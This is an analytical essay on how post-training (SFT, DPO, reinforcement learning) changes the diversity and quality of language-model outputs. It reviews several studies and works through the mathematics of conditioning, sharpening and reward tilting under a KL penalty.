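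That result suggests some narrowing among good outputs, but the evidence has limits. The measures cover only wording, some accepted answers were invalid, and longer texts may have had an advantage. The separate set of Japanese answers came from base models, which could favour the base versions. A smaller comparison in Khmer used answers from tuned models instead and showed the same pattern for Gemma, but on only nine questions.

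### Results for writing tasks

Shypula and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with ten prompts each for creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming. They used a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, in place of the tests they had run on code. It scored each response on points such as structure and originality, and rated the similarity of randomly chosen pairs.

In creative writing, tuned models had much lower raw diversity than base models (d = −3.21) but higher effective diversity. The effective diversity gap was d = 0.80 when the formula weighted each pair by quality scores, and d = 1.67 when it counted only pairs that passed fixed thresholds. Tuned models also had higher effective diversity in the other two tasks. In brainstorming, where people usually ask for several ideas, preference tuning had no clear advantage over SFT (d = 0.15).

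Cohen's d doesn't show how much extra variety a user gets, since it measures a gap against the spread of the models' scores. The scores themselves are more revealing. For Llama 3.1 on the writing tasks, with no examples in the prompt, they were as follows, out of 100:

| Model | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| 8B Tulu, SFT only | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
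| 8B Tulu, DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| 8B Tulu, reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| 8B Llama-Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |
| 70B base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| 70B Tulu, SFT only | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| 70B Tulu, DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| 70B Tulu, reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| 70B Llama-Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

For the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning doubled effective diversity. Preference training then raised quality by about half and cut raw diversity by half or more, so effective diversity stayed roughly the same. The larger base model already wrote better responses, so post-training had less to fix. Its DPO version matched the base model in effective diversity, and its reinforcement-learning version was slightly below.

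These scores depend heavily on the prompt, however. With two examples, the 70B base model's effective diversity fell to 10.1, while the reinforcement-learning version scored 18.6. With examples and a request for reasoning, the base model scored 17.8 and the reinforcement-learning version 19.6. Across the three kinds of prompt, preference tuning looks better than in the table, but the prompt without examples is closest to how most people use an assistant.

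Meta's own tuned versions are an exception to the general result, with lower effective diversity than their base models at both sizes. Their quality scores are also oddly low. The 8B Llama-Instruct scored barely higher than its base model, while a Tulu model built on the same base scored 91. The prompt format may have suited Llama-Instruct badly, in which case the figures are weak evidence about the effects of its post-training.

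Like a win rate, a quality score for single responses doesn't measure repetition across responses. Only the similarity ratings can, so the result depends heavily on how the formula combines them with the quality scores.

### How the formulas weigh quality

In the weighted version, the effective diversity of two responses is the product of three scores between 0 and 1:

$$d(g, g') = \mathrm{difference}(g, g') \times \mathrm{quality}(g) \times \mathrm{quality}(g').$$

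The score for a pair of stories multiplies their two quality scores by the difference between the stories. Two mediocre stories with quality scores of 0.5 and nothing in common therefore get 0.25, the same as two perfect stories with a difference of 0.25. Doubling the quality of both stories quadruples the score, while doubling their difference only doubles it. That is reasonable if a pair is useful only when both stories are good, but it gives quality a lot of weight.

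This choice changes the result. The 8B version with reinforcement learning has nearly twice the effective diversity of its base model. If quality counted only once, multiplying the averages in the table would give both of them about 22.5 and the SFT version about 35.

The pairwise formula for programs has a different problem. As printed in the paper, $d$ is 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and do the same thing, and 1 otherwise, so a valid program and an invalid one count as different. Suppose 16 of 32 programs are valid and all 16 do the same thing. Then $16 \times 16 = 256$ of the 496 pairs are mixed, and the pairwise score is 0.52. The first formula gives $1/32$, or about 0.03, because there is only one distinct working behavior.

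A model that wrote 32 valid copies of the same program would get a pairwise score of 0, and breaking half of them would raise its score. An appendix to the paper fixes this by giving 0 whenever either output is invalid. The error hardly affects the published results for code, because Shypula and colleagues used the first formula for most of them and applied the pairwise formula only after removing invalid programs. But anyone who applied the uncorrected rule to unfiltered outputs could mistake unreliability for diversity.

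### How many samples to draw

Even a sound formula gives different verdicts at different sample sizes. If a model gives good answer $i$ the probability $p_i$, the chance that the answer never appears in $K$ samples is $(1-p_i)^K$. The expected number of distinct good answers is therefore

$$\sum_i \big[1 - (1-p_i)^K\big].$$

Take an invented case with 100 good answers to a prompt. A base model spends 20% of its probability on them, spread evenly, so each has a probability of 0.2%. The other 80% goes to bad text. A tuned model puts 95% on just five of the good answers, or 19% each. The expected numbers of distinct good answers are:

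| Samples | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 5.0 |

The base model overtakes the post-trained model at about 26 samples. Correct measurements would therefore show that post-training more than doubled the useful variety at ten samples but reduced it by nearly three quarters at 100.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models have more effective diversity in sets of 32 samples, the only size they used. Those models' valid programs were more repetitive, which suggests that SFT models could catch up in a larger set. The same uncertainty applies to their finding that the smallest models they tested, with as few as 500 million parameters, produced the most distinct valid programs per parameter. The researchers note that, with more attempts, some kinds of model might run out of new programs sooner than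 others.

Real models cross over in this way on a closely related measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Averaged over many problems, pass@k has the same form as the sum above, with $p_i$ as the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) used pass@k to compare base and tuned models on tasks that include *tool calls*, or commands to other software. For the largest models, the average pass@k of the base models overtook that of the tuned models at about 22 attempts and was clearly ahead at 128.

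Post-training let the smallest models, with three or four billion parameters, solve a wider range of problems. It taught them basic skills that the base versions lacked, such as formatting a tool call correctly. As with the writing tasks, a weak base model had more to gain from post-training than a strong one. These curves count only solved problems, though, so they don't show whether a model can solve the same problem in different ways.

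The same comparison measured consistency, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. The base models' consistency dropped to nearly zero as $k$ grew, while the tuned models' stayed much higher, even at the sizes where base models eventually solved more problems. Anyone who relies on a single attempt would still be better off with the tuned model.

The right number of samples therefore depends on whether a program or a person checks them. In the invented case, 100 samples from the base model contain about 80 bad answers. If a program can reject those automatically, as it can when a researcher generates code to train another model, the 18 distinct good answers may be well worth the extra sampling. A person reading the answers would probably give up long before the base model had produced more distinct good answers than the assistant.

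Some measures build in this limit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) describes a score that accounts for a user's patience by giving later answers less credit. A user with an 80% chance of continuing after each answer reads five on average. In the invented case, five samples contain about one distinct good answer from the base model and about 3.3 from the tuned one. The paper's preferred measure, *diversity coverage*, is how much of the range of valid answers a set includes, regardless of their order. That suits someone who collects answers from several models and can sort through them later.

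Another option is to use measures that don't depend on the number of samples. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) defines *validity* as the total probability a model gives to valid responses, and *diversity* as the effective number of valid responses the model uses, divided by the number that exist. In the invented case, the base model has a validity of 0.20 and a diversity of 1, and the tuned model has 0.95 and 0.05. When the answers a model uses are all equally likely, as they are here, these figures are enough to reconstruct both columns of the table above.

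The definition treats all valid responses as equally good, so it can't distinguish a model that dropped 95 mediocre answers from one that dropped 95 excellent ones. It also requires a complete set of valid responses, which is easy to list for "Name a planet in the solar system" but impossible to list for "Write a story about a lighthouse."

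## How much of the lost diversity was bad output

Nobody can list every good answer to an open-ended question, so researchers have to use samples to estimate how much good text post-training removes. Lake and colleagues looked for useful content that appeared in a base model's answers but not in the tuned model's, and found little. Karouzos and colleagues removed the wrong answers from both kinds of model and found that, on some tasks, most of the loss of diversity remained.

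### Useful content missing from tuned answers

Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the helpfulness, from 1 to 5, of the same Llama 2 answers in which they had found more shared words after post-training. Some of the questions were contested, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and others were open-ended, such as who was the greatest woman in history. On the contested questions, the average rating rose from 2.21 for the base model to 4.78 for the tuned one. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412.

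The researchers compared a tuned answer to each open-ended question with five base-model answers. GPT-4 rated how fully the tuned answer covered the information in each base answer, from 1 (the base answer is completely new) to 5 (it adds nothing), and how helpful each base answer was. Few base answers were both helpful and poorly covered, which suggests that post-training suppressed little useful content. The poorly covered answers were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly made points that the tuned answer already contained. One of the base model's samples was a block of JSON, a format for storing data, which would not have helped a user.

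Part of the variety lost between answers reappeared within single answers. For the contested questions, GPT-4 sorted each answer into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the tuned model presented both sides much more often and was more consistent across samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from *distributional pluralism*, where different samples give different views, to *Overton pluralism*, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Someone who reads only one answer is better off with the tuned model, because which side they got from the base model would depend on chance.

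This is good evidence for the quality-control argument on questions of this kind, but it depends on long answers. On the open-ended questions, the tuned model's answers averaged 552 words, nearly four times the base model's 149, leaving room for more views. An assistant that had to answer in 50 words would leave most views out, and might leave out the same ones every time. Fairly short answers can also be very similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another tuned model in the study, averaged 98 words per answer on the contested questions, and its answers had an average word overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the tuned Llama. The coverage test used only Llama's tuned model, so it doesn't show how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's shorter answers left out.

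Length also undermines a second version of the test, which measured coverage by shared words. Suppose every word of a 149-word base answer appears in a 552-word tuned answer, and neither answer repeats a word. The Jaccard index is still only $149/552 \approx 0.27$, so a short answer looks poorly covered whatever it contains. Short answers are probably also less helpful, so length alone could produce the pattern the researchers found. GPT-4's ratings of coverage don't have this problem.

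GPT-4 scored each answer as a whole, so a rambling answer with one original suggestion would get a low mark for helpfulness, and losing that suggestion would count as little loss. GPT-4 is also a tuned model and may favour the style of answer that post-training produces. Lake and colleagues read a small sample of its ratings and generally agreed with its ranking of the answers. This is reassuring about how it rated clear failures, but less so about how it rated unusual ideas.

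The choice of questions suits the argument. The researchers left out coding, rewriting and summarising, and none of the questions required a story or a poem. Leaving out creative writing matters because a long answer can include five tips for managing time, whereas a story can't include five alternative stories.

### Where the diversity went during training

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 models, all with 7 billion parameters, on a wider range of tasks. The 15 tasks included mathematics, code, summaries and stories. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt, and most tasks had 500 prompts. One model was the base model. Three were stages of Think, the version with two teachers, which reasons at length before it answers, and three were stages of Instruct, the version with broader training data, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model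 to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The row for Instruct doesn't show that diversity partly recovered during training. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the broader training data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of what had returned. The order of training therefore affects how much diversity each stage appears to remove.

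RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but also most of the base model's faults. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model rated RL-Zero's stories above the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero's diversity therefore doesn't prove that a good assistant can be as varied as a base model.

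### Separating errors from narrowing

None of these totals distinguishes a lost error from a lost good answer. For six tasks, a program could check each answer, which allowed Karouzos and colleagues to measure diversity twice. $D_a$ is the average embedding distance between all the answers to a prompt, and $D_c$ is the same average for the correct answers only. The share of the loss that comes from narrowing among good outputs is then

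$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}},$$

and the rest is the quality-control share. If post-training removed errors and left the variety of correct answers alone, $D_c$ would stay the same and the narrowing share would be zero. Unlike effective semantic diversity, $D_c$ gives a model no credit for getting more answers right.

The paper's text puts the narrowing share at 83% for IFEval, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. IFEval consists of requests with checkable instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems. The paper also lists the diversity scores, which give somewhat different shares. For the final Instruct model they work out as follows:

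| Task | All answers: base | All answers: tuned | Correct only: base | Correct only: tuned | Narrowing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

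The final Think model's shares on the first five tasks run from 65 to 95%. Most of the table's figures differ only slightly from those in the text, but the MBPP figures reverse the conclusion. The table attributes 38% of the loss on MBPP to errors and 62% to narrowing, so the text may have swapped the two. A separate comparison of program structure fits the 62% figure for narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average structural difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

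Premise 2 is that post-training mostly removes text that no user wants. On five of these six tasks, most of the measured loss was among answers that passed the test. This is a serious problem for the premise, though how serious depends on what each test checks and which prompts it covers.

IFEval has the highest narrowing share and the weakest test of quality. An answer is correct if it meets the stated constraints, which concern its form. A dull or muddled answer in the right form would pass, so some of the variety counted as good may be text that nobody wants. A stricter test would probably raise the quality-control share.

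HumanEval has the opposite problem. A prompt counts towards $D_c$ only if the model answered it correctly at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model solved 14% of the 164 problems at least once, and 1.6% of its single attempts succeeded. That is only about 42 correct programs, so at most about 20 problems could have had two. (Elsewhere the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 18%, which would leave more problems.) The tuned models solved nearly every problem. If the base model's figure comes from a few easy problems, where correct programs can't vary much, it understates the base model's variety, and the real narrowing share is above 10%.

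The base model's failures on HumanEval may also be a poor measure of its ability to program. It solved 24% of the MBPP problems on the first attempt, and both sets contain short Python tasks. A gap that large suggests that the form of the HumanEval prompts caused many of the failures, as with other completion traps. In that case, much of what post-training removed was uncertainty about the task.

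The comparison is fairer on GSM8K and MBPP, where the base and tuned models solved similar numbers of problems within 16 attempts. On GSM8K, all the models solved about 95%. So the shares attributed to narrowing on these two tasks, 62 to 70%, are the most reliable in the study.

Whether that narrowing matters depends on premise 4, the claim that whatever else disappears is worth little. On GSM8K, the Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different answers, was about 1.7 for the base model's correct answers and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the tuned models'. The real gap is probably wider, because the base model had only about half as many correct answers to compare, but there was little variety to lose. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score from 56% to 80% and Think's by only 0.4 points, but Think still scored far higher. Someone who wants the answer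 to a word problem therefore has no reason to prefer the base model.

### Narrower without being better

If quality control explained the narrowing, a model that lost accuracy should regain some variety. Karouzos and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this, although they designed it to find out whether Think's long reasoning causes its narrow answers. They made the final Think model answer without reasoning first. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but its diversity score barely rose, from 0.051 to 0.052.

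They conclude that removing the reasoning doesn't restore diversity. That holds for mathematics, but their scores for summaries show a large recovery:

| Source of the texts | Diversity: with reasoning | Diversity: without | Win rate: with reasoning | Win rate: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

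The win rates measure how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the output to a reference summary. Diversity roughly doubled, and quality fell sharply. For summaries, at least some of the missing variety seems to have been bad output, as the quality-control argument predicts.

The TruthfulQA results are worse for the argument. Think kept 21% of the base model's diversity there and Instruct 33%, yet accuracy fell slightly, from 10% to between 8 and 9%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 fell from 29% to about 20%. Scores this low suggest very strict marking, so the absolute scores may not mean much. But a model that had mainly stopped giving wrong answers should have scored higher than before.

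### Trimming before the comparison

Both studies sampled their models at low temperatures, which removes some of the base model's bad text before anyone measures it. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes about 2,150 times as likely at 0.6. Using the same settings for every model simplifies the comparison, but these settings probably make the share of lost diversity that was bad output look smaller than it would at temperature 1.

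To measure the effect of the lower temperature, the researchers also sampled the base model at its recommended temperature of 1. The lower temperature had reduced semantic diversity by an average of 11%, which is small next to the losses from post-training. However, the recommended settings also include a nucleus threshold of 0.7, which can discard up to 30% of the probability at each step, so neither set of samples shows the base model's full distribution.

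The study by Lake and colleagues has a different bias, because they used a temperature of 0.5, which turns odds of 100 to 1 into 10,000 to 1. With five answers per question, they would rarely have seen an unusual answer, good or bad. Their finding that little useful content disappeared therefore applies to the base model's more typical answers and can't rule out the loss of rare ones.

### Stories have no correct answer

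Post-training made Olmo's stories much better, according to the judge, but much less varied, and most of both changes came from supervised fine-tuning. After that stage alone, Instruct's Vendi score had fallen from the base model's 6.9 to 3.2, and its win rate against the base model was 93%. The later stages raised the win rate by about four points and lowered the Vendi score by about a fifth, to 2.6.

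Karouzos and colleagues couldn't split this loss into errors and narrowing, because $D_c$ requires a set of correct answers and no program can check whether a story is correct. The win rate shows that the tuned stories were nearly always better than the base model's, but it can't replace that check, because a story can lose the comparison and still be worth reading.

A judge could set a pass mark, but the split would then depend on the mark. The average distance between stories was 0.54 for the base model and 0.20 for the tuned ones, a drop of 0.34. Suppose all the tuned stories pass. If a lenient judge fails only incoherent text, leaving base-model stories with an average distance of 0.50, the narrowing share is $0.30/0.34$, or 88%. If a strict judge passes only a few polished base-model stories with an average distance of 0.25, the share is $0.05/0.34$, or 15%.

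### Longer answers and total uncertainty

Tuned models usually write longer answers than base models, and most measures of diversity are sensitive to length. Cheng and colleagues point out that a long text reuses more words, which lowers the share of distinct word sequences. An embedding also represents a long text with the same number of values as a short one, which can blur differences in meaning. Some of the apparent loss of diversity may therefore come from length.

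Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results. Answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA average 137 and 142 words, but their diversity scores are very different (0.128 and 0.262). However, this comparison is between tasks and averages over all 13 models, so it doesn't show whether length affects the gap between a base model and a tuned one on the same task.

To take length into account, Cheng and colleagues define *Canopy Entropy*, which treats all the possible responses to a prompt as the branches of a tree. At each step $t$, let $H_t$ be the model's uncertainty about what comes next, including whether to stop. If $N$ is the length of the response, Canopy Entropy is the expected sum over a whole response:

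$$\mathrm{CE}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right] = H(N \mid X) + H(Y_{1:N} \mid N, X).$$

The right-hand side splits the total into uncertainty about the length and uncertainty about the text once the length is known. The measure adds up uncertainty across tokens instead of averaging it, so a long response can have a high total even if each token is fairly predictable.

The researchers estimated the total uncertainty in a response for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four tasks, with 100 responses to each of 100 prompts. The total was lower for the tuned version than for the base version in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were both in story writing, where it rose by 2% for Qwen and 29% for Gemma. Gemma's uncertainty per token fell by more than half, but its total rose because its stories got longer. Dividing the total by the uncertainty per token gives an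 average length of about 330 tokens for the base version and about 1,120 for the tuned one.

The increase depends on the estimation method and the prompt. When the estimates used the top 5,000 tokens at each step instead of the top 100, Gemma's increase shrank to 4%, well within the margin of error, and Qwen's total fell by 25%. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma's total fell by 46%, partly because the short example answers led the tuned model to write less. The base models had also often fallen into completion traps on these prompts, so the original comparison was partly between full responses and one-line fragments.

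Canopy Entropy doesn't measure quality or meaning, so it counts two wordings of the same plot as different responses. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested how uncertainty per token related to differences in meaning between responses. After adjusting for length and task, they found the relationship was nearly three times as steep in tuned models. They conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty into variety of meaning more efficiently.

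Another explanation is that extra uncertainty has diminishing returns. If a base model's responses already vary a lot, more randomness can't add much variety, whereas a little more could add a lot to a tuned model's responses. The same analysis found less semantic diversity in tuned models at a given length and level of uncertainty. The analysis supports the view that some of the base models' uncertainty was unproductive, but it had no quality scores, so it can't show how much was bad output.

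### Why the conclusions differ

All three studies found that post-training usually makes a model's output more predictable, and the two that measured quality found large improvements on most tasks. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and longer answers largely explain the lost diversity, but Karouzos and colleagues find that the explanation depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuning reorganises uncertainty instead of just reducing it. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things as a loss.

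Suppose a base model answers a contested question with a short "yes" half the time and a short "no" the other half. After post-training, the model always gives a long answer that explains both sides, in slightly different words each time. By the coverage test, nothing useful is missing. The average distance between answers falls steeply, because every answer now has the same content. Canopy Entropy could rise, because the answers are much longer.

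One of the largest losses in the Olmo study is ambiguous in the same way. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes disputed questions of value, both final tuned models lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues warn that training of this kind risks imposing a single perspective, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared. The models may have settled on one opinion, or they may have started to describe several opinions in every answer, as Llama 2 did. Sorting the PRISM answers by the positions they take would help distinguish these possibilities.

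## Removing bad outputs compared with sharpening the whole distribution

The quality-control argument is about removing bad responses, but training can also narrow a model's output by favouring common responses over rare ones, or by favouring the highest-scoring responses over others that are nearly as good. All three changes have a simple mathematical form, and comparing them shows how much narrowing the argument can justify.

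### Three operations on one distribution

Suppose a base model has only four possible responses to "Suggest a name for a bakery." A, B and C are good names, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. D is the next exercise on a worksheet, with a probability of 0.50.

*Conditioning* drops the bad responses and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. If the good responses have a total probability of $p(G)$, each of them gets

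$$p_G(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(G)},$$

and each bad response gets 0. This is the complete form of *targeted suppression*, which means removing unacceptable outputs while keeping the relative odds of the acceptable ones.

*Sharpening* raises every probability to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}.$$

It makes likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer, and it uses no information about quality.

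*Reward tilting* multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward $r(y)$:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives rewards more influence. With $\alpha = 2$ for sharpening, and with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$ for tilting, the four responses end up as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Odds of A to C |
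|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 6 to 1 |
| Conditioning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 6 to 1 |
| Sharpening | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 36 to 1 |
| Tilting | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00006 | 44 to 1 |

Squaring the probabilities makes the output worse because the bad response was already the most common one. A diversity score wouldn't reveal this, since the two operations give similar scores. The effective number of responses (the exponential of the entropy) is 3.1 for the base model, 2.5 after conditioning and 2.2 after squaring.

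The last column follows from how each operation treats the odds between two responses:

| Operation | Odds of $y_1$ to $y_2$ |
|---|---|
| Conditioning, if both are good | $p(y_1)/p(y_2)$ |
| Sharpening | $\big(p(y_1)/p(y_2)\big)^{\alpha}$ |
| Tilting | $\big(p(y_1)/p(y_2)\big)\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$ |

### When sharpening removes bad outputs

Sharpening does better if the bad half of the distribution is scattered. Suppose 50 different bad continuations, each with a probability of 1%, replace D. Squaring the probabilities then cuts the total share of bad continuations from 50% to about 4%.

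In general, squaring multiplies the odds of getting a good response by $m_G/m_B$, where $m_G$ is the average probability of the individual good responses, weighted by how often each occurs, and $m_B$ is the same average for bad responses. In the original example, $m_G$ is 0.23 and $m_B$ is 0.50, so the odds get worse. When the bad responses are scattered, $m_B$ is 0.01, and the odds improve by a factor of 23.

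So sharpening works as quality control when better responses are more likely. A problem with one right answer and many different wrong ones may meet this condition, but a question with a popular misconception doesn't. Even when the condition holds, sharpening also narrows the range of good responses. The odds of A to C still rise to 36 to 1, and C falls from 5% to 2%.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how far sharpening alone can go. Without training the models further, they tried to sample whole responses from the distribution raised to the power of 4. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening word begins a single response that has a probability of 40%, and another begins three responses that have 20% each. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of the first word from 40% to 31%, because the other word has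 a total probability of 60%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses raises it to 57%, because the 40% response goes from twice as likely as each of the others to four times as likely.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du used an approximate method called Metropolis–Hastings. The software writes a block of text, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with odds that favour the one with the higher sharpened probability. It does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, so it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

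For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on a lot of mathematics, the percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole responses | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

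The sampler had no access to the right answers, so likelihood must have tracked correctness fairly well on these tests. Lowering the temperature alone produced about three quarters of the gain on MATH500.

Karan and Du also report that their method avoids the loss of diversity that comes with reinforcement learning. Given many attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved about as many problems as the base model and more than the model trained with reinforcement learning. But this result doesn't measure how varied the solutions to each problem were. Sampling exactly from the fourth power of the base model's distribution would turn odds of 2 to 1 between two correct solutions into 16 to 1. The method's ten rewrites per block only approximate that distribution, so its solutions may be more varied than the formula implies.

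Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and got weaker results. Compared with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, the method raised accuracy on MATH500 by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points across three base models. They report coverage for only one model, Qwen3-4B. Given eight attempts at each problem, it solved 400 of the 500 problems with the method and 408 with ordinary sampling.

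There was no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition loops resemble response D because they are bad text to which the model assigns high probability.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the base model, Qwen3-4B, write answers to AIME problems, but used the reinforcement-trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at only about 4% of positions but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they kept the trained model's opening word but used the base model's most likely token at later disagreements, accuracy was only 14.7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from tokens that the base model didn't rank first.

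Too much sharpening can also make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained models to write the responses that were most probable under their original versions. One small tuned Qwen model reached 63.5% on MATH500 partway through training but finished at 19.6%. Every extra token lowers the probability of a response, so the model had learned to write very short ones. Without this reward for brevity, it finished at 60.0%. The same model trained on correct answers finished at 66.9%, without a collapse.

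### Why training with rewards tilts the distribution

Reward tilting matters because it is the exact solution to the usual objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the model starts with the distribution $p$ and training can produce any distribution $q$, the objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

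$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses. The denominator is then $Z\,p_\beta(y)$, which gives

$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the objective has a single maximum, at $q = p_\beta$.

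In the bakery example, conditioning scores 0.881 on this objective and tilting scores 0.898. Tilting scores higher because it raises the average reward from 0.95 to 0.98, which outweighs its slightly larger penalty. That 0.03 gain in reward comes with a drop in the probability of C from 10% to 2%.

Differences in reward among the good names cause a little more than half of the total narrowing. Removing D lowers the effective number of responses from 3.1 to 2.5, and shifting probability from B and C to A lowers it further to 1.7. If all three names had a reward of 1.0, tilting would remove D just as thoroughly but leave their probabilities at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

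A pass/fail reward therefore comes close to conditioning. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for how close. If a share $s$ of the base model's responses pass, the share that pass after tilting is

$$\mu = \frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-s) + s\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\mu$ approaches 1 and the tilted distribution approaches the conditioned one. To be right 90% of the time, a base model that is right half the time needs a $\beta$ of about 0.45, while one that is right 10% of the time needs about 0.23. At $\beta = 0.45$, the bakery model with equal rewards would give A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.54, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.10.

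With unequal rewards, a $\beta$ of 0.45 would also preserve most of the variety among the good names. The odds of A to C would rise only from 6:1 to about 9:1, but D would still appear in 11% of responses. Lowering $\beta$ removes more of the bad output but also magnifies every difference among the good responses, so developers can't use it to remove D without also changing the balance among the good names.

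### When the objective favours a single answer

The best-known paper on this subject, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger claim in its title. It argues that common training objectives have an optimum with little diversity, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. The mathematics shows this in only two situations.

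In one case, rewards differ and $\beta$ is small. If two responses start out equally likely but their rewards differ by 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.001 makes the higher-reward response $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. This ratio is more than $10^{43}$, so the lower-reward response will never appear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of $\beta$ as commonly used. A reward difference of 0.1 could easily come from noise in a reward model or from raters' typicality bias.

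In the other case, the correct responses all have the same reward but very different base probabilities. Their relative odds stay the same as in the base model at any value of $\beta$. If the base model gives one correct proof 1,000 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, however weak the penalty.

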